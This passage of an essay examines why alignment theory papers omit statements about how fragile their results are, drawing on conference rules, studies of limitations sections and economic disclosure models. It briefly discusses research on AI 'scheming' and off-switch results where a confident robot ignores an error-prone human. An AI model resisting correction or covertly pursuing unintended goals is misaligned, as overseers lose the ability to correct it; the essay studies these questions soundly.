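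Andrew Dickson made the general objection the following year in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a post on LessWrong. He argued that proofs can give strong guarantees about programs and other symbolic systems, but only approximate ones about the physical world. The most important threats, such as engineered diseases, involve bodies and societies that nobody can model or measure precisely enough for a proof to cover them. He also doubted that AI assistance would soon change this.

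Again, an outsider described the fragility in a separate piece. But Tegmark and Omohundro had not claimed the work was finished, and their paper ends with a list of unsolved challenge problems. Tegmark leads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, yet the claim that only one approach is safe is reassuring about that approach as well as alarming about all the others. The episode therefore doesn't fit a simple story in which people who want alarm exaggerate and people who want calm object. The word "guarantee" strengthens both the reassurance and the alarm, and a robustness statement would weaken that word.

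### Sincere belief, and the price of overclaiming

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield et al., 2025) examines a related pressure in research on "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that an AI system's developers didn't intend. It compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes, when researchers relied on striking anecdotes and read too much into them. Many of the people who report scheming are sincerely worried about advanced AI and belong to a small, close community, which the paper warns makes bias and groupthink likely.

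Their subject is experiments, where a prior belief can affect how an observer interprets what a system did. Although a prior belief can't make an invalid proof valid, it can affect which assumptions seem natural and how confidently an author expects a theorem to generalize, as Turner and colleagues expected of theirs. A paper influenced in this way would contain few statements about robustness even if nobody had decided to withhold any.

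Advocates also have a selfish reason to be careful, because critics can use an exposed overclaim against the whole cause. Thorstad moves from the weaknesses of the power-seeking arguments to the attention that governments pay to existential risk, and then to whether poverty, global health and climate change deserve more priority. He names no official who relied on a theorem, so the theorems' influence on policy is unknown, but he shows that a campaign could lose attention and priority if its mathematics supports less than it appeared to. 80,000 Hours is cautious and calls the evidence for its concerns "far from definitive" in its summary, where a busy reader is most likely to see it.

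This deterrent works only on people who expect someone to check their claims. A theorist who submits to a conference, or an organization that wants experts to take it seriously, can expect a critic like Givoli or Thorstad sooner or later. Someone who summarizes a paper for people who will never read it risks much less by writing "demonstrated" where the paper has "tend to".

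## Conference rules, what authors say about them, and what papers contain

Referees decide which papers a machine learning conference accepts, so an author who submits a theorem can expect several critics. The conferences publish their instructions to authors and referees, so anyone can check how a robustness statement could hurt or help a submission under the rules.

### What fits in the main text

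NeurIPS (2026) allows main-track submissions nine pages of content, including figures and tables but not references, technical appendices or the checklist. ICML, another large machine learning conference, allows eight pages in 2026, plus unlimited pages of references and appendices. A discussion of limitations in the main text uses up some of this space. The rules for NeurIPS's separate track on evaluations and datasets list Limitations among the sections that must fit within the nine pages.

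Natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language, has a different rule. Its shared reviewing system, ACL Rolling Review, requires papers to include a section titled "Limitations", which doesn't count toward the page limit.

| Where the paper goes | Pages of main text | Does a Limitations section there use them up? |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS, main track | 9, or 10 once accepted | Yes |
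| ICML | 8 | Yes |
| ACL Rolling Review, long paper | 8 | No |
| ACL Rolling Review, short paper | 4 | No |

How much the page limit matters depends on what the author wants to add. A plain-language robustness statement for the off-switch theorem takes a little over 100 words, perhaps a fifth of a page. A full analysis with derivations and plots might take two pages, which is more than a fifth of a NeurIPS paper and a quarter of an ICML paper. So the page limit is a good reason to leave out the analysis but a poor reason to leave out its conclusion. Turner's remark about limited space, for example, was about a rule he later stated in three sentences.

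Authors can move the full analysis to an appendix, but NeurIPS tells reviewers that they don't have to read the supplementary material. Reviewers may therefore miss an analysis placed there, whether it would have helped the paper or hurt it. This suits authors who are short of space and also those who are nervous about referees, so a reader who finds a counterexample in an appendix can't tell why it was put there.

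Two features of the NeurIPS process could help to separate these motives. Appendices have no page limit, and accepted papers get a tenth page after the referees have made their recommendations. Authors who cut a robustness statement for lack of room could have put it in the appendix at submission, then moved it to the main text after acceptance. Authors who feared the referees had reason to leave it out of the appendix too, and could wait until acceptance to add it. Someone could compare submitted and final versions to see which pattern is more common.

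Fragility results may also appear in the written exchange with reviewers. Authors may answer each review in up to 10,000 characters and may include new results. NeurIPS publishes the reviews and discussion for every paper it accepts. If a referee asks what happens when the human makes mistakes, a good answer may be public without reaching the paper, and a count limited to papers would miss it.

### What the rules ask for, and what earns a score

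NeurIPS rejects a paper without review if it lacks the checklist. For the checklist's question about theoretical assumptions, NeurIPS (2022) wanted each assumption stated or referenced in the theorem itself. An author can do this by adding the words "for a rational human" to the theorem.

The rules only weakly enforce the request to discuss robustness to violated assumptions. In its 2026 handbook, NeurIPS reminds reviewers that answering "no" to some checklist questions is typically not grounds for rejection. This protects authors who admit they haven't done something, but it also lets authors skip the request without much risk.

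NeurIPS has promised since 2021 to instruct reviewers not to penalize honesty about limitations, and ACL Rolling Review uses the same wording. The 2026 handbook tells reviewers that they should generally reward authors for being upfront. The older passage also warns authors that they might fare worse if reviewers discover a limitation the paper doesn't acknowledge.

That warning gives authors a reason to disclose a limitation only if reviewers are likely to discover it. A reviewer can easily see that a study used only English text. But to discover that a robot may defer less to a better-informed human, she would have to construct something like the file-deletion example herself, in the limited time she has for each of several papers. Reviewers are therefore least likely to discover the kind of weakness that a fragility statement would report.

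On the review form, reviewers rate quality, clarity, significance and originality from 1 to 4, then give an overall score from 1 to 6. They also say whether the authors have adequately addressed limitations, but they answer in words, either writing "yes" or suggesting improvements. Honesty has no separate score, so reviewers can reward it only through one of the other scores.

Reviewers could consider fragility when they judge a paper's quality. Under that criterion, the general NeurIPS guidance has them ask whether authors are careful and honest about the strengths and weaknesses of their work. The guidance for theory papers puts correctness first, followed by whether the assumptions are appropriate, which reviewers judge partly by the "standard norms of the existing literature". If earlier papers all assume a perfectly rational human, the next author can do so with little explanation. This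 is reasonable because theorists need common settings in which to compare results, but it lets an untested assumption pass from paper to paper.

The originality score also leaves room for robustness work. NeurIPS says a paper can be original without introducing a new method if it offers new insight into existing ones. For theory papers, a new angle on an established problem can count as significant. A robustness analysis could meet both descriptions if it finds something interesting.

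NeurIPS (2026) introduced a choice of five contribution types for 2026, including Theory and Negative Results. Modest fragility findings are unlikely to qualify as Negative Results, because the result must contradict a popular belief and change how researchers approach an important question. One qualifying example is a 2017 paper by Kleinberg and colleagues on why a risk score can't satisfy several definitions of fairness at once. A proof that a linear classifier cannot separate a nonlinear boundary would not qualify, because researchers already expect that result.

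The finding that telling a human more can make a robot defer to her less would have a fair chance of meeting this standard. A designer might find it more useful to know that a robot 90 per cent sure it is right ignores a human who errs more than 10 per cent of the time, but that finding probably would not meet the standard.

An author couldn't easily publish a small robustness result as a separate paper in the same round. NeurIPS prohibits "thin slicing", the submission of two or more very similar papers in the hope that one gets in, and may reject both if one would make the other too incremental. ICML now treats every paper an author submits in 2026 as prior work for that author's other submissions. These rules protect referees from having to review many near-duplicates, but they also mean that a small robustness result has to share space in the original paper with the main theorem.

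### What researchers told interviewers

Conference rules don't show what authors expect referees to do. Smith, Amershi and colleagues (2022), in *REAL ML*, asked 30 researchers about this while developing exercises to help people recognize and describe the limitations of their work. The study predates the NLP mandate and most of the 2026 rules. NeurIPS had already introduced its checklist, but as far as the team knew, no major machine learning venue required a Limitations section.

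The study had three stages:

- In the first, they interviewed 20 machine learning researchers, whom they recruited through Twitter. They chose them at random from groups with similar experience and location, after setting aside volunteers who hadn't both written and reviewed a paper. Each interviewee brought a paper of their own and looked for its limitations as if it were still unpublished.
- They then interviewed six people who knew machine learning but had expertise in neighbouring fields, such as psychology or research ethics. Some had answered the same call for volunteers, and Smith and colleagues approached others directly.
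- Finally, four researchers from their own institutions or among close collaborators tried a nearly finished version of the exercises on papers they were about to submit, and answered a survey.

Over half of the participants mentioned the fear that disclosing limitations makes rejection more likely. One said they tried to disclose only a few of the limitations they knew of, because they didn't want to give reviewers "fuel", but also thought that mentioning too few could get a paper rejected. Another typically listed three or four, partly to avoid admitting too many to the reviewers. Two researchers with less than five years' experience said their advisers had told them they were pointing out too many limitations.

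In these remarks, researchers admit to leaving out limitations they knew about. The public record on alignment theory contains no such admission, from Turner or anyone else. Neither ignorance nor the difficulty of the mathematics can explain an omission that the author describes as deliberate. The advisers' comments also suggest that people learn early to be cautious about disclosing limitations, perhaps before a referee has ever penalized them for doing so.

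The interviews can't show how common the practice is. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their participants may have been more open to discussing limitations than most. If so, other researchers may be even more reluctant to disclose them. But people with a grievance about referees may also have been more likely to volunteer. The interviews also can't show whether the fear is justified, which would take an experiment on reviewers.

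Participants also mentioned page limits. One found it hard to compress limitations into the space available, and several didn't know which to put first. More space would not have helped another participant, who could have written two more pages about a music dataset that contained only Western music but thought a machine learning audience would probably find them a waste of time.

Several participants said that reviewers' preference for general results had led them to play down or omit limitations. "You want to overemphasize your generalizability—even if it isn't necessarily true," one said. Smith and colleagues connect this with *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane et al., 2021), which found that generalizability was the third most common value expressed in highly cited papers from two major conferences.

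Valuing generality can help robustness as well as harm it. It gives theorists a reason to prove results under weaker assumptions, as Turner and Tadepalli did when they dropped optimality, but no reason to report that an assumption can't be dropped. We also can't infer what authors left out from the values expressed in highly cited papers, since a paper may praise generality and still describe its limits carefully.

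### The one theorist in the sample

Only one interviewee listed learning theory as an area of expertise. This researcher described a limitation, from a theoretical perspective, as "when the assumptions are removed, your stuff doesn't work anymore."

The definition treats an assumption as either present or absent, but an assumption can also be weakened. If we remove rationality from the off-switch game entirely, so that the human answers at random, the robot gains nothing by consulting her. If we weaken it slightly, so that she errs one time in a hundred, a robot that is 60 per cent sure its action is right still gains nearly the full benefit. (With stakes of ±10, deferring is then worth 5.9, compared with 6 if the human never errs and 2 if the robot acts at once.) A theorist who thinks only about removal may conclude that listing the assumptions already discloses the limitations, since everyone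 knows that a theorem's conclusion may not hold without them.

Elsewhere in the interview, the same theorist took a broader view and wanted authors to acknowledge how strong their assumptions are and consider how the research question relates to policy and real applications. The exercises include a list of seven types of limitation. One is robustness, which covers how sensitive the results are to "minor violations of assumptions". After reading the list, the theorist recognized new limitations in their own paper and said that all seven types could apply to it.

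This person had between five and ten years' experience and could readily define the term, but still overlooked things until a list of questions brought them to mind. It is only one case, but it fits the suggestion that Turner knew his conditions too well to notice that readers needed them explained. The exercises are fairly quick. Recognizing limitations takes about 45 minutes, and exploring them and writing them up takes at least another hour. A theorist who discovers a sensitivity this way would still have to calculate how large it is.

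### A compulsory section with free space

If fear of referees and lack of space are the main obstacles, a conference could try to remove both by requiring every paper to disclose its limitations, so that no author stands out for doing so, and by allowing extra space for it. Two leading NLP conferences, EMNLP and ACL, have done roughly this. They made a Limitations section compulsory for accepted papers, starting with EMNLP 2022 and ACL 2023.

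Almost all papers complied with the mandate to include a Limitations section. Thaeprasit and colleagues analysed 16,067 of these sections and found that fewer than 10 per cent of papers had one before the mandate. The share rose to 97.8 per cent at EMNLP 2022 and 100 per cent at EMNLP 2025. Of the 15,944 papers that the two conferences accepted under the mandate, 95 had no separate section. Fifty of these discussed limitations elsewhere in the paper, and the other 45 had no paragraph labelled as limitations.

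The sections are short, however. The median length at both conferences in 2025 was 139 words, although ACL Rolling Review doesn't count the section towards the page limit. At ACL the median had been 191 words in 2021, when authors wrote these sections voluntarily. Meanwhile the average number of different types of limitation per section rose, at EMNLP from 1.9 in 2020 to 3.0 in 2025. Dividing the median length by this average gives a rough idea of the space each type gets:

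| Conference and year | Median words in the section | Average number of types | Words per type, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMNLP 2020 (voluntary) | 152.5 | 1.90 | 80 |
| ACL 2021 (voluntary) | 191 | 2.44 | 78 |
| ACL 2023 (compulsory) | 138 | 2.89 | 48 |
| EMNLP 2025 (compulsory) | 139 | 3.02 | 46 |

About 46 words per type is enough to name a weakness but hardly enough to say how much it matters. The statement about human error in the off-switch game would take more than twice as many words, or about three quarters of a typical section.

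Authors write very little about limitations even when they can write as much as they like, which suggests that page limits are not the complete explanation. Limitations sections became shorter after the mandate, but this doesn't necessarily mean that anyone became less forthcoming. Before the mandate, only authors with something to say had a reason to include the section, and the mandate added thousands who might otherwise have written nothing. A fair comparison would follow the same authors before and after the change.

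### From flaws in the method to limits of scope

Thaeprasit and colleagues also examined what the sections contain. They used a language model to code each statement by type and checked its coding against human annotators on a sample of papers. The model also proposed new codes, grouped similar ones and suggested how to handle each group, and the team confirmed or changed these suggestions. Two codes are much more common than the rest. *Scope Limitation* covers boundaries that a paper's authors chose, such as the languages or models they left out. *Methodological Constraints* covers restrictions built into the method, including its mathematical assumptions.

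Statements about scope overtook those about built-in constraints when the mandate arrived. Scope statements appeared in about 30 per cent of sections in 2020 and in over 65 per cent by 2025, while statements about built-in constraints peaked in 2021 and then fell sharply. Authors who had to admit something may have chosen the least embarrassing admission. "We tested only English" describes a boundary, which a reader can easily take as a plan for the next paper, while "Our similarity measure misses part of what we want to measure" describes a flaw.

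The data don't establish this. Percentages in the paper's appendix imply that only about 77 sections date from 2020 and 88 from 2021, so the early part of the trend describes a small group of volunteers. Thaeprasit and colleagues also point out that large language models spread through the field at the same time. These gave researchers a new limit to report, the size or family of the models tested. It appeared in one section in 2020 and in 17.5 per cent of sections in 2025.

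Many of these boundaries are probably genuine, as when an author can't afford to test a bigger model. Scope came up more often in papers with no author from a large company than in papers written entirely within large companies (63.6 against 56.6 per cent), as one would expect if university researchers had less computing power.

### Future work and good news

In 2025, Thaeprasit and colleagues identified 90 papers whose Limitations section contained nothing they counted as a limitation. Some of these sections only proposed further research. For example, an author might write that extending the study beyond two datasets is future work, without saying that the present results cover only two. All 90 papers satisfy a rule that requires a heading, and they are twice as many as the 45 that had no labelled discussion of limitations in the whole period of the mandate.

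More often, authors place a limitation next to future work or strong results. To test whether this order was a coincidence, Thaeprasit and colleagues compared it with the order after shuffling the statements within each paper. Excluding neighbouring statements that are also limitations, 40 per cent of the statements directly after a limitation describe future work, compared with 33 per cent in the shuffled versions, and 17.5 per cent of those directly before one report strong results, compared with 11.8 per cent. Authors are particularly likely to report strong results just before admitting that their method performed poorly. About 23 per cent of these admissions directly follow such a report, against an expected 9 per cent.

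These differences are real but not large, and the order of two sentences doesn't reveal why an author chose it. It is sensible to mention future work after a limitation, because readers will want to know whether anyone can fix it. Some authors report that they have already tried. When authors warn that a model may have seen the test data during training, their next statement describes a step they took against the problem in 24 per cent of cases, twice the rate expected by chance. The equivalent in a theory paper would be to acknowledge a strong assumption and then show what happens without it.

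### Looking for assumption sensitivity in the codes

The final list has 40 codes for limitations, and none of them stands for a result that fails when an assumption is weakened. Five come near it:

| Code | Share of papers | What it covers | How it differs from assumption sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methodological Constraints | 39.8% | Restrictions built into the method, including mathematical assumptions | An author can name the assumption without saying what happens if it fails |
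| Generalization Gap | 15.0% | Worse or uncertain performance on new data, languages or tasks | Concerns how a trained system transfers, and includes cases nobody has tested |
| Theoretical Gap | 4.3% | Methods that work without a proof or a known cause | The theorem is missing, so there are no conditions to vary |
| Hyperparameter Sensitivity | 2.8% | Results that depend on training settings or random seeds | Concerns a setting that the researcher controls |
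| Prompt Sensitivity | 2.0% | Output that changes with the wording of an instruction | Concerns the input to a system |

The last two come closest to reporting fragility, because they record that a small change can alter a result. Together they cover at most 4.8 per cent of the total, assuming no paper had both. That figure may understate how often NLP researchers examine sensitivity, since they can report such tests in the main experiments, which the study didn't cover.

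Papers may contain robustness statements even though no code covers them. The language model could propose new codes but did so conservatively. In a test on 150 papers, when human annotators found a type of statement missing from the original list, the model put it under an acceptable existing code 35 per cent of the time. A sentence saying that a theorem fails without independent errors could therefore have ended up under Methodological Constraints. Human annotators agreed much less about that code than about scope (0.34 against 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement), so it may cover a mixture of things. Thaeprasit and colleagues have released their data, so a reader could search the 6,382 papers under that code for robustness statements.

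### What alignment theorists would probably do with a heading

NLP papers mostly report experiments, and the easiest limitation for an experimenter to admit is that she didn't test something. A theorist can just as easily write "We consider one human and one decision." Both admissions are short and true, but neither shows what would happen in the cases left out, such as one with two humans. Judging by the NLP record, if a conference required a Limitations section from alignment theorists, almost all of them would probably write one, and many would fill it with sentences like this.

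Some evidence also suggests that the habit would spread across specialities. Thaeprasit and colleagues compared 29 research areas within NLP and found that about 97 per cent of combinations of area and limitation didn't differ significantly from the field's average. Authors in different areas report much the same things, possibly because they imitate one another's limitations sections. But the areas all belong to one field with one set of referees, and none consists mainly of proofs.

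A robustness statement doesn't need a heading either, as the off-switch paper shows. The NeurIPS request to discuss how far results hold when assumptions are violated is closer to what a reader needs, because it concerns content and lets authors choose where to put it. NeurIPS requires authors to publish the completed checklist in the same file as the accepted paper, so readers can see who answered "yes" to the limitations question and then look for a robustness statement in the text.

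The fear of referees probably carries over to theorists more directly than the findings about what NLP papers contain, since a theorist who submits to NeurIPS faces the same review form as an experimenter. But it may affect theorists differently, because an experimenter can hide a limitation by leaving it out, whereas a theorist has to state the assumptions in the theorem, where every referee will see them. The theorist can still leave out that the result collapses without an assumption, and a referee who hadn't worked that out may think less of a theorist who admits it.

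## Models and experiments on why silence persists

A referee can see that a paper has no robustness statement, even though she can't see the calculation the author left out. If referees treated every missing statement as a sign of fragile results, authors with robust results would include one, and authors with moderately robust results would soon have to do the same. Economists have studied this reasoning since the early 1980s, mostly for firms and investors. The examples below extend their models to robustness statements about theorems, using invented numbers.

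### The unravelling argument

*Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) credits the argument to Grossman and Hart (1980), Grossman (1981) and Milgrom (1981). Kevin Smith of Stanford University explains it with students' grades in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*. Suppose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0, and only students with at least 3.8 reveal theirs. Anyone judging a student who reveals nothing will then expect an average of 2.9. Students above 2.9 therefore do better to reveal their grades, which lowers the expected average for the rest to 2.45. This process, called unravelling, continues until every student has revealed their grades.

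Let q measure how well a theorem's conclusion holds up when its assumptions are plausibly weakened, from 0 if it fails at the slightest change to 1 if it survives every one. Suppose that q is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that each author knows her own q and can prove it. Readers value a paper at q if she reports it, and otherwise at the average q of the papers that don't report. If nobody reports, that average is 0.5, so authors with q above 0.5 gain by reporting. The average among the rest is then 0.25, so those above 0.25 report too, and the average falls to 0.125. After ten rounds, fewer than one author in a thousand is still silent.

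Alignment theory doesn't look like this, so at least one premise must be wrong for it. The wrong premise may be that authors can prove what they report. *Covert learning and disclosure* notes that unravelling can break down when senders can verify only part of their information. A theorist can prove that a result survives a specific change, such as a small error rate, but not that it survives every change a critic might think of. If she reports that she looked for counterexamples and found none, a referee has to take that on trust.

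### What a small cost does

Another possible explanation for the silence is a disclosure cost, which Verrecchia added to the argument in 1983. Zhu points out in *Verrecchia (1983)*, a set of slides on that paper, that Verrecchia's result is the same as Grossman's when the cost is zero.

Let c be the cost of reporting q, in the same units as readers' valuation. An author who reports ends up with q − c. If T is the value of q at which she is indifferent, silent papers have an average of T/2, so

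T − c = T/2, which gives T = 2c.

| Disclosure cost c | Authors who stay silent | Readers' valuation of a silent paper |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20% | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 40% | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 60% | 0.3 |
| 0.5 or more | 100% | 0.5 |

At c = 0.1, for example, an author with q = 0.15 would get 0.05 by reporting but gets 0.1 by saying nothing.

Under a page limit, reporting how fragile a result is takes the same space for every author, but only those with fragile results stay silent. If authors care how highly readers value the paper, a reassuring paragraph justifies its space better than a damaging one of the same length. Page limits can therefore lead them to omit damaging findings more often than reassuring ones that took equal effort, even if they don't fear for their standing. This makes the imbalance a weaker test of motives than it would be if page limits affected all findings equally.

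Smith mentions a common criticism of the model, that its cost doesn't depend on the news. This matters because *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that costs alone don't rule out full disclosure. Full disclosure fails only if some managers end up worse off by disclosing and paying the cost than if investors had learned the worst possible news for free. A fixed cost puts authors with q near zero in that position. If the cost were 0.3q instead, an author who reported would keep 0.7q, which is never below zero, so everyone would report. Real costs probably fall as q rises, because "The result holds at any error rate" takes one line, while a result that fails at some error rates needs a threshold and an explanation of when it matters.

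The cost of disclosure can also fall with time. Zhu suggests that this could explain why firms delay reports, since a lower cost means a lower threshold for disclosure. If the cost is 0.3 while a paper is under review and 0.1 after acceptance, authors with q between 0.2 and 0.6 will disclose only after acceptance. Turner's strongest warning about his power-seeking theorems came after publication, although he had also changed his mind by then. Zhu's other explanation for delay is that a manager may withhold bad news in the hope that good news will offset it. A theorist who has found a counterexample may likewise wait to see whether she can repair the theorem.

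Authors as a group lose from reporting, even though each one who reports acts in her own interest. In Smith's version, disclosure doesn't change the average price, so firms would prefer to commit to never disclosing. With c = 0.1, readers value papers at 0.5 on average whether or not anyone reports, but the 80 per cent of authors who report each lose 0.1, an average loss of 0.08 per paper. The benefit goes to people who want to use the theorems and need to know which ones they can rely on. Authors therefore have little collective reason to ask for a stricter norm.

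### When readers can't tell who has checked

Silence can persist even when disclosure costs nothing. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) asks why managers are reluctant to release information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings. In its model, some managers have no information and can't prove it.

If every author who had run a robustness check reported it, readers would know that silent authors hadn't checked, and would value their papers at 0.5. An author who had found q = 0.1 could then do better by staying silent, because readers would assume they hadn't checked either. So some authors with bad results don't report them, and readers can't mark down those authors' papers without also marking down the papers of everyone who never checked.

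Let p be the share of authors who have run the check, and let reporting be free. The threshold T equals the average q of silent papers, which mix the unchecked ones with those whose authors found less than T:

T = [(1 − p) · ½ + p · T · T/2] / [(1 − p) + p · T].

Solving for T gives

T = (√(1 − p) − (1 − p)) / p.

| Authors who have checked | Threshold T | Papers with a statement | Papers whose authors hide a finding | Papers whose authors never checked |
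|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.47 | 11% | 9% | 80% |
| 50% | 0.41 | 29% | 21% | 50% |
| 80% | 0.31 | 55% | 25% | 20% |
| 95% | 0.18 | 78% | 17% | 5% |

In the first row, about 11 per cent of papers include a statement about fragility. Most of the rest lack one because their authors don't know how fragile the results are. Authors knowingly withhold information in only about one silent paper in nine. As checking becomes more common, a larger share of the remaining silence is deliberate.

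In the model, the share of papers that don't mention robustness is √(1 − p), where p is the share of authors who checked it. Counting robustness statements would therefore give a rough estimate of p. If 30 per cent of papers included one, p would be 1 − 0.7², or 51 per cent.

When the two models are combined, unrun checks reduce disclosure more than the disclosure cost does, at least in this example. With p = 0.2 and a disclosure cost of 0.1, about 9 per cent of papers carry a statement. Removing the cost raises this to 11 per cent. If the cost stays but every author runs the check, it rises to 80 per cent. Other numbers would change the gap, but the share of papers with a statement can never exceed the share of authors who have something to report.

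Smith recommends the cost model where managers clearly have the information, as when firms redact contracts they have to file. He thinks Dye's model may suit cases where outsiders can't tell whether managers have it, such as drug companies whose trial results arrive at unknown times. Alignment theory has both kinds of case. A reader may reasonably suspect that an author who doesn't report the error threshold for the off-switch game could have worked it out, but can't tell whether anyone has managed the calculation for a theorem about long sequences of decisions.

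Neither model allows for an author who volunteers bad news against her own interest, though the off-switch and power-seeking papers both contain some. Managers also volunteer bad news. Smith cites a 2020 paper by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma, who found that voluntary disclosure models can't explain how often firms forecast it. He suggests that managers may want a reputation for being forthcoming, or may fear being sued if they keep quiet. The first motive could well apply to theorists.

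### Whether to run the check at all

Dye's model takes the share of informed authors as given. In *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) let sellers decide whether to test their products. They find that a seller will test and disclose the result unless disclosure is mandatory, a conclusion they call paradoxical.

The same thing can happen with theorems. Suppose a conference requires authors to report every robustness check they have run, and everyone complies. Readers then know that an author who reports no check hasn't run one, and they value her paper at 0.5. If she did run a check, she would have to report the result, and her paper would still be worth 0.5 on average. Since checking takes an afternoon and doesn't raise the paper's expected value, she doesn't check.

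Without the rule, she can check in private and report the result only if it is good. If silence is worth 0.5, she gets 0.75 on average in the half of cases where q is above 0.5, and she stays silent and gets 0.5 in the rest. Her overall average is 0.625, so she gains 0.125 by checking. Other authors can reason the same way, which makes readers more suspicious of silence and checking more attractive. When silence is worth s, the gain from checking is (1 − s)²/2, which rises to about 0.28 at s = 0.25. If checking takes no time or effort, everyone ends up checking and reporting.

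The paradox arises from a duty to report what one knows, which an author can satisfy by staying ignorant. A duty to find out would not have this effect. The NeurIPS guidance on violated assumptions is closer to a duty to find out, though a weak one.

Authors may also ignore a duty to report. Dye (2013), in *Voluntary Disclosure and the Duty to Disclose*, assumes that firms weigh the penalty for being caught against the cost of complying. Firms in his model may have to pay damages, but nobody is likely to search a theorist's notebook for an unreported counterexample. If authors hide bad news despite the rule, they are in the same position as when reporting is voluntary, with the same incentive to check.

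### Do readers distrust silence?

All these models assume that readers draw the right conclusion from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this assumption in a laboratory game. A sender decides whether to reveal private information to a receiver, who then acts on what she knows or guesses. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable ones. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what they hadn't been told, at least without repeated feedback. How much senders withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average.

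The unravelling stops even if only some readers are naive. Suppose every author knows her q, reporting is free, and authors with q below T stay silent. Half of a paper's readers ignore the missing statement and assume q = 0.5, while the other half correctly infer an average q of T/2. The value of silence is then ½ · ½ + ½ · T/2, which equals T when T is 1/3, so a third of authors stay silent. If only one reader in five is naive, a sixth stay silent.

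Readers of theory papers seldom get timely feedback. A reader who didn't treat a paper's silence about fragility as a warning learns that she was wrong only when somebody works out how fragile the result is. For the off-switch game, some of that work took eight years. Montero and Sheth (2019), in *Naivety about hidden information*, point out that the theory depends on readers being extremely sceptical about everything undisclosed, which is hard to expect of people who seldom find out what was hidden.

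Theorems also have several assumptions, and an author can report on only some of them. In the experiment in *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, senders could disclose more than one attribute. Senders expected receivers to become more suspicious about the attributes left out, particularly when only one was disclosed, but receivers didn't. If readers of theory behave the same way, an author can analyse sensitivity to the assumption that makes the result look best and expect few questions about the others. A partial analysis, like the off-switch paper's treatment of human error, may also be innocent.

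*When Public Signals Backfire* reports an experiment in which receivers saw a public signal related to the sender's information, in addition to anything the sender disclosed. When the signal was more favourable, senders disclosed less and receivers relied on it more to guess what was hidden. Receivers could end up knowing less than they would have without the signal. Acceptance at a selective conference might have a similar effect for theoretical papers. In the example, if the naive half of readers assume that an accepted paper has q = 0.8, although referees never examined its robustness, the share of silent authors rises from 33 to 53 per cent.

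Referees are trained critics, so they may be more suspicious than laboratory participants. But how suspicious they should be also depends on what authors know. If only a fifth of authors have run the check, silence should be valued at 0.47, barely below the 0.5 assigned by a reader who infers nothing from it. A referee who is untroubled by a missing robustness statement may therefore be reasoning correctly in a field where few authors run the check.

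### How much an admission harms a reputation

In the cost model, authors decide whether to speak based on what they believe the cost to be, so the fear of rejection that researchers described to Smith, Amershi and colleagues matters even if it is exaggerated. If the true cost is 0.1 but authors think it is 0.3, 60 per cent of them stay silent instead of 20 per cent. It is therefore worth finding out whether scientists exaggerate the cost.

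Fetterman and Sassenberg (2015), in *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists*, surveyed 281 published scientists, mostly psychologists, recruited through Twitter, Facebook, mailing lists and word of mouth. Each was randomly assigned one of four scenarios. In two of them, the scientist imagined that another laboratory had twice failed to reproduce one of their own findings, one they were proud of, and had published and blogged about the failure. In the other two, the finding was someone else's. In one scenario of each pair, the original researcher then wrote online that it looked as if they had been wrong. In the other, the researcher stood by the effect.

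Participants rated the damage on 15 items, from 1 to 5, with higher numbers meaning a worse reputation.

| Scenario | Researcher admits being wrong | Researcher stands by the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Own finding: expected judgement of others | 2.85 | 2.90 |
| Someone else's finding: participant's own judgement | 2.09 | 2.38 |

People who imagined their own finding failing expected a worse reputation than participants gave another researcher in that position. The averages were 2.87 and 2.24, a large difference of about one standard deviation. Participants judging somebody else were kinder to a researcher who admitted the mistake, by about half a standard deviation, but those imagining their own case expected an admission to make almost no difference to their total score.

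On one of the five measures, suspicion of the researcher's other work, people seemed to misjudge the direction of an admission's effect. They expected an admission to raise suspicion of their own other work (3.04 against 2.86), but an admission lowered their suspicion of other researchers' work (2.05 against 2.27). The contrast between these two patterns was statistically significant, but neither difference was significant on its own, and the other four measures showed no such contrast.

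The wording of the questions confounds the main finding. Questions about the respondent's own failure began "Other scientists would", while questions about someone else's began "I would", so the study compares what people expect of their colleagues with what they say about themselves. If scientists think they are fairer than their colleagues, the gap would appear even if they had no special worry about their own reputation. Asking how *other scientists* would judge someone else's failure would have separated the two explanations.

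Fetterman and Sassenberg acknowledge that participants may have reported what they felt they ought to think, and that active Twitter users may have favoured replication more than most. They also had no neutral condition, so they can't say how much a failed replication harms anyone in absolute terms. *The Reproducibility Movement in Psychology* interprets the same data more cautiously, as clear evidence that researchers worry, and suggests that some of the worry may be well founded.

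### Praise for the scientist, doubt about the result

*Scientists' Reputations Are Based on Getting It Right, Not Being Right* (Ebersole, Axt and Nosek, 2016) surveyed 4,786 American adults, 428 undergraduates and 313 psychology researchers, about half of them faculty. Respondents read that a Researcher X had found and published an interesting result. They rated X's ability, X's ethics and the likelihood that the result was true, then rated all three again for each of several things that might happen next.

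The effect sizes below come from the general public and are in standard deviations, measured from the first rating.

| What happened next | Ability | Ethics | Truth of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another researcher replicated the result | +0.27 | +0.28 | +0.57 |
| X failed to replicate it and published the failure | +0.26 | +0.44 | Fell |
| X failed to replicate it and dismissed the failure | −0.34 | −0.29 | Fell |
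| X moved on without following up | −0.50 | −0.40 | −0.24 |

Researchers who published a failure to replicate their own finding were seen as just as able as those whose finding someone else had replicated, and as more ethical. When another laboratory reported the failure, the original researcher's reputation also improved if they agreed that the finding might be wrong or ran a follow-up study. Criticizing the replication damaged their reputation. Respondents who were researchers themselves gave similar answers, though they were more forgiving when the original researcher moved on without responding.

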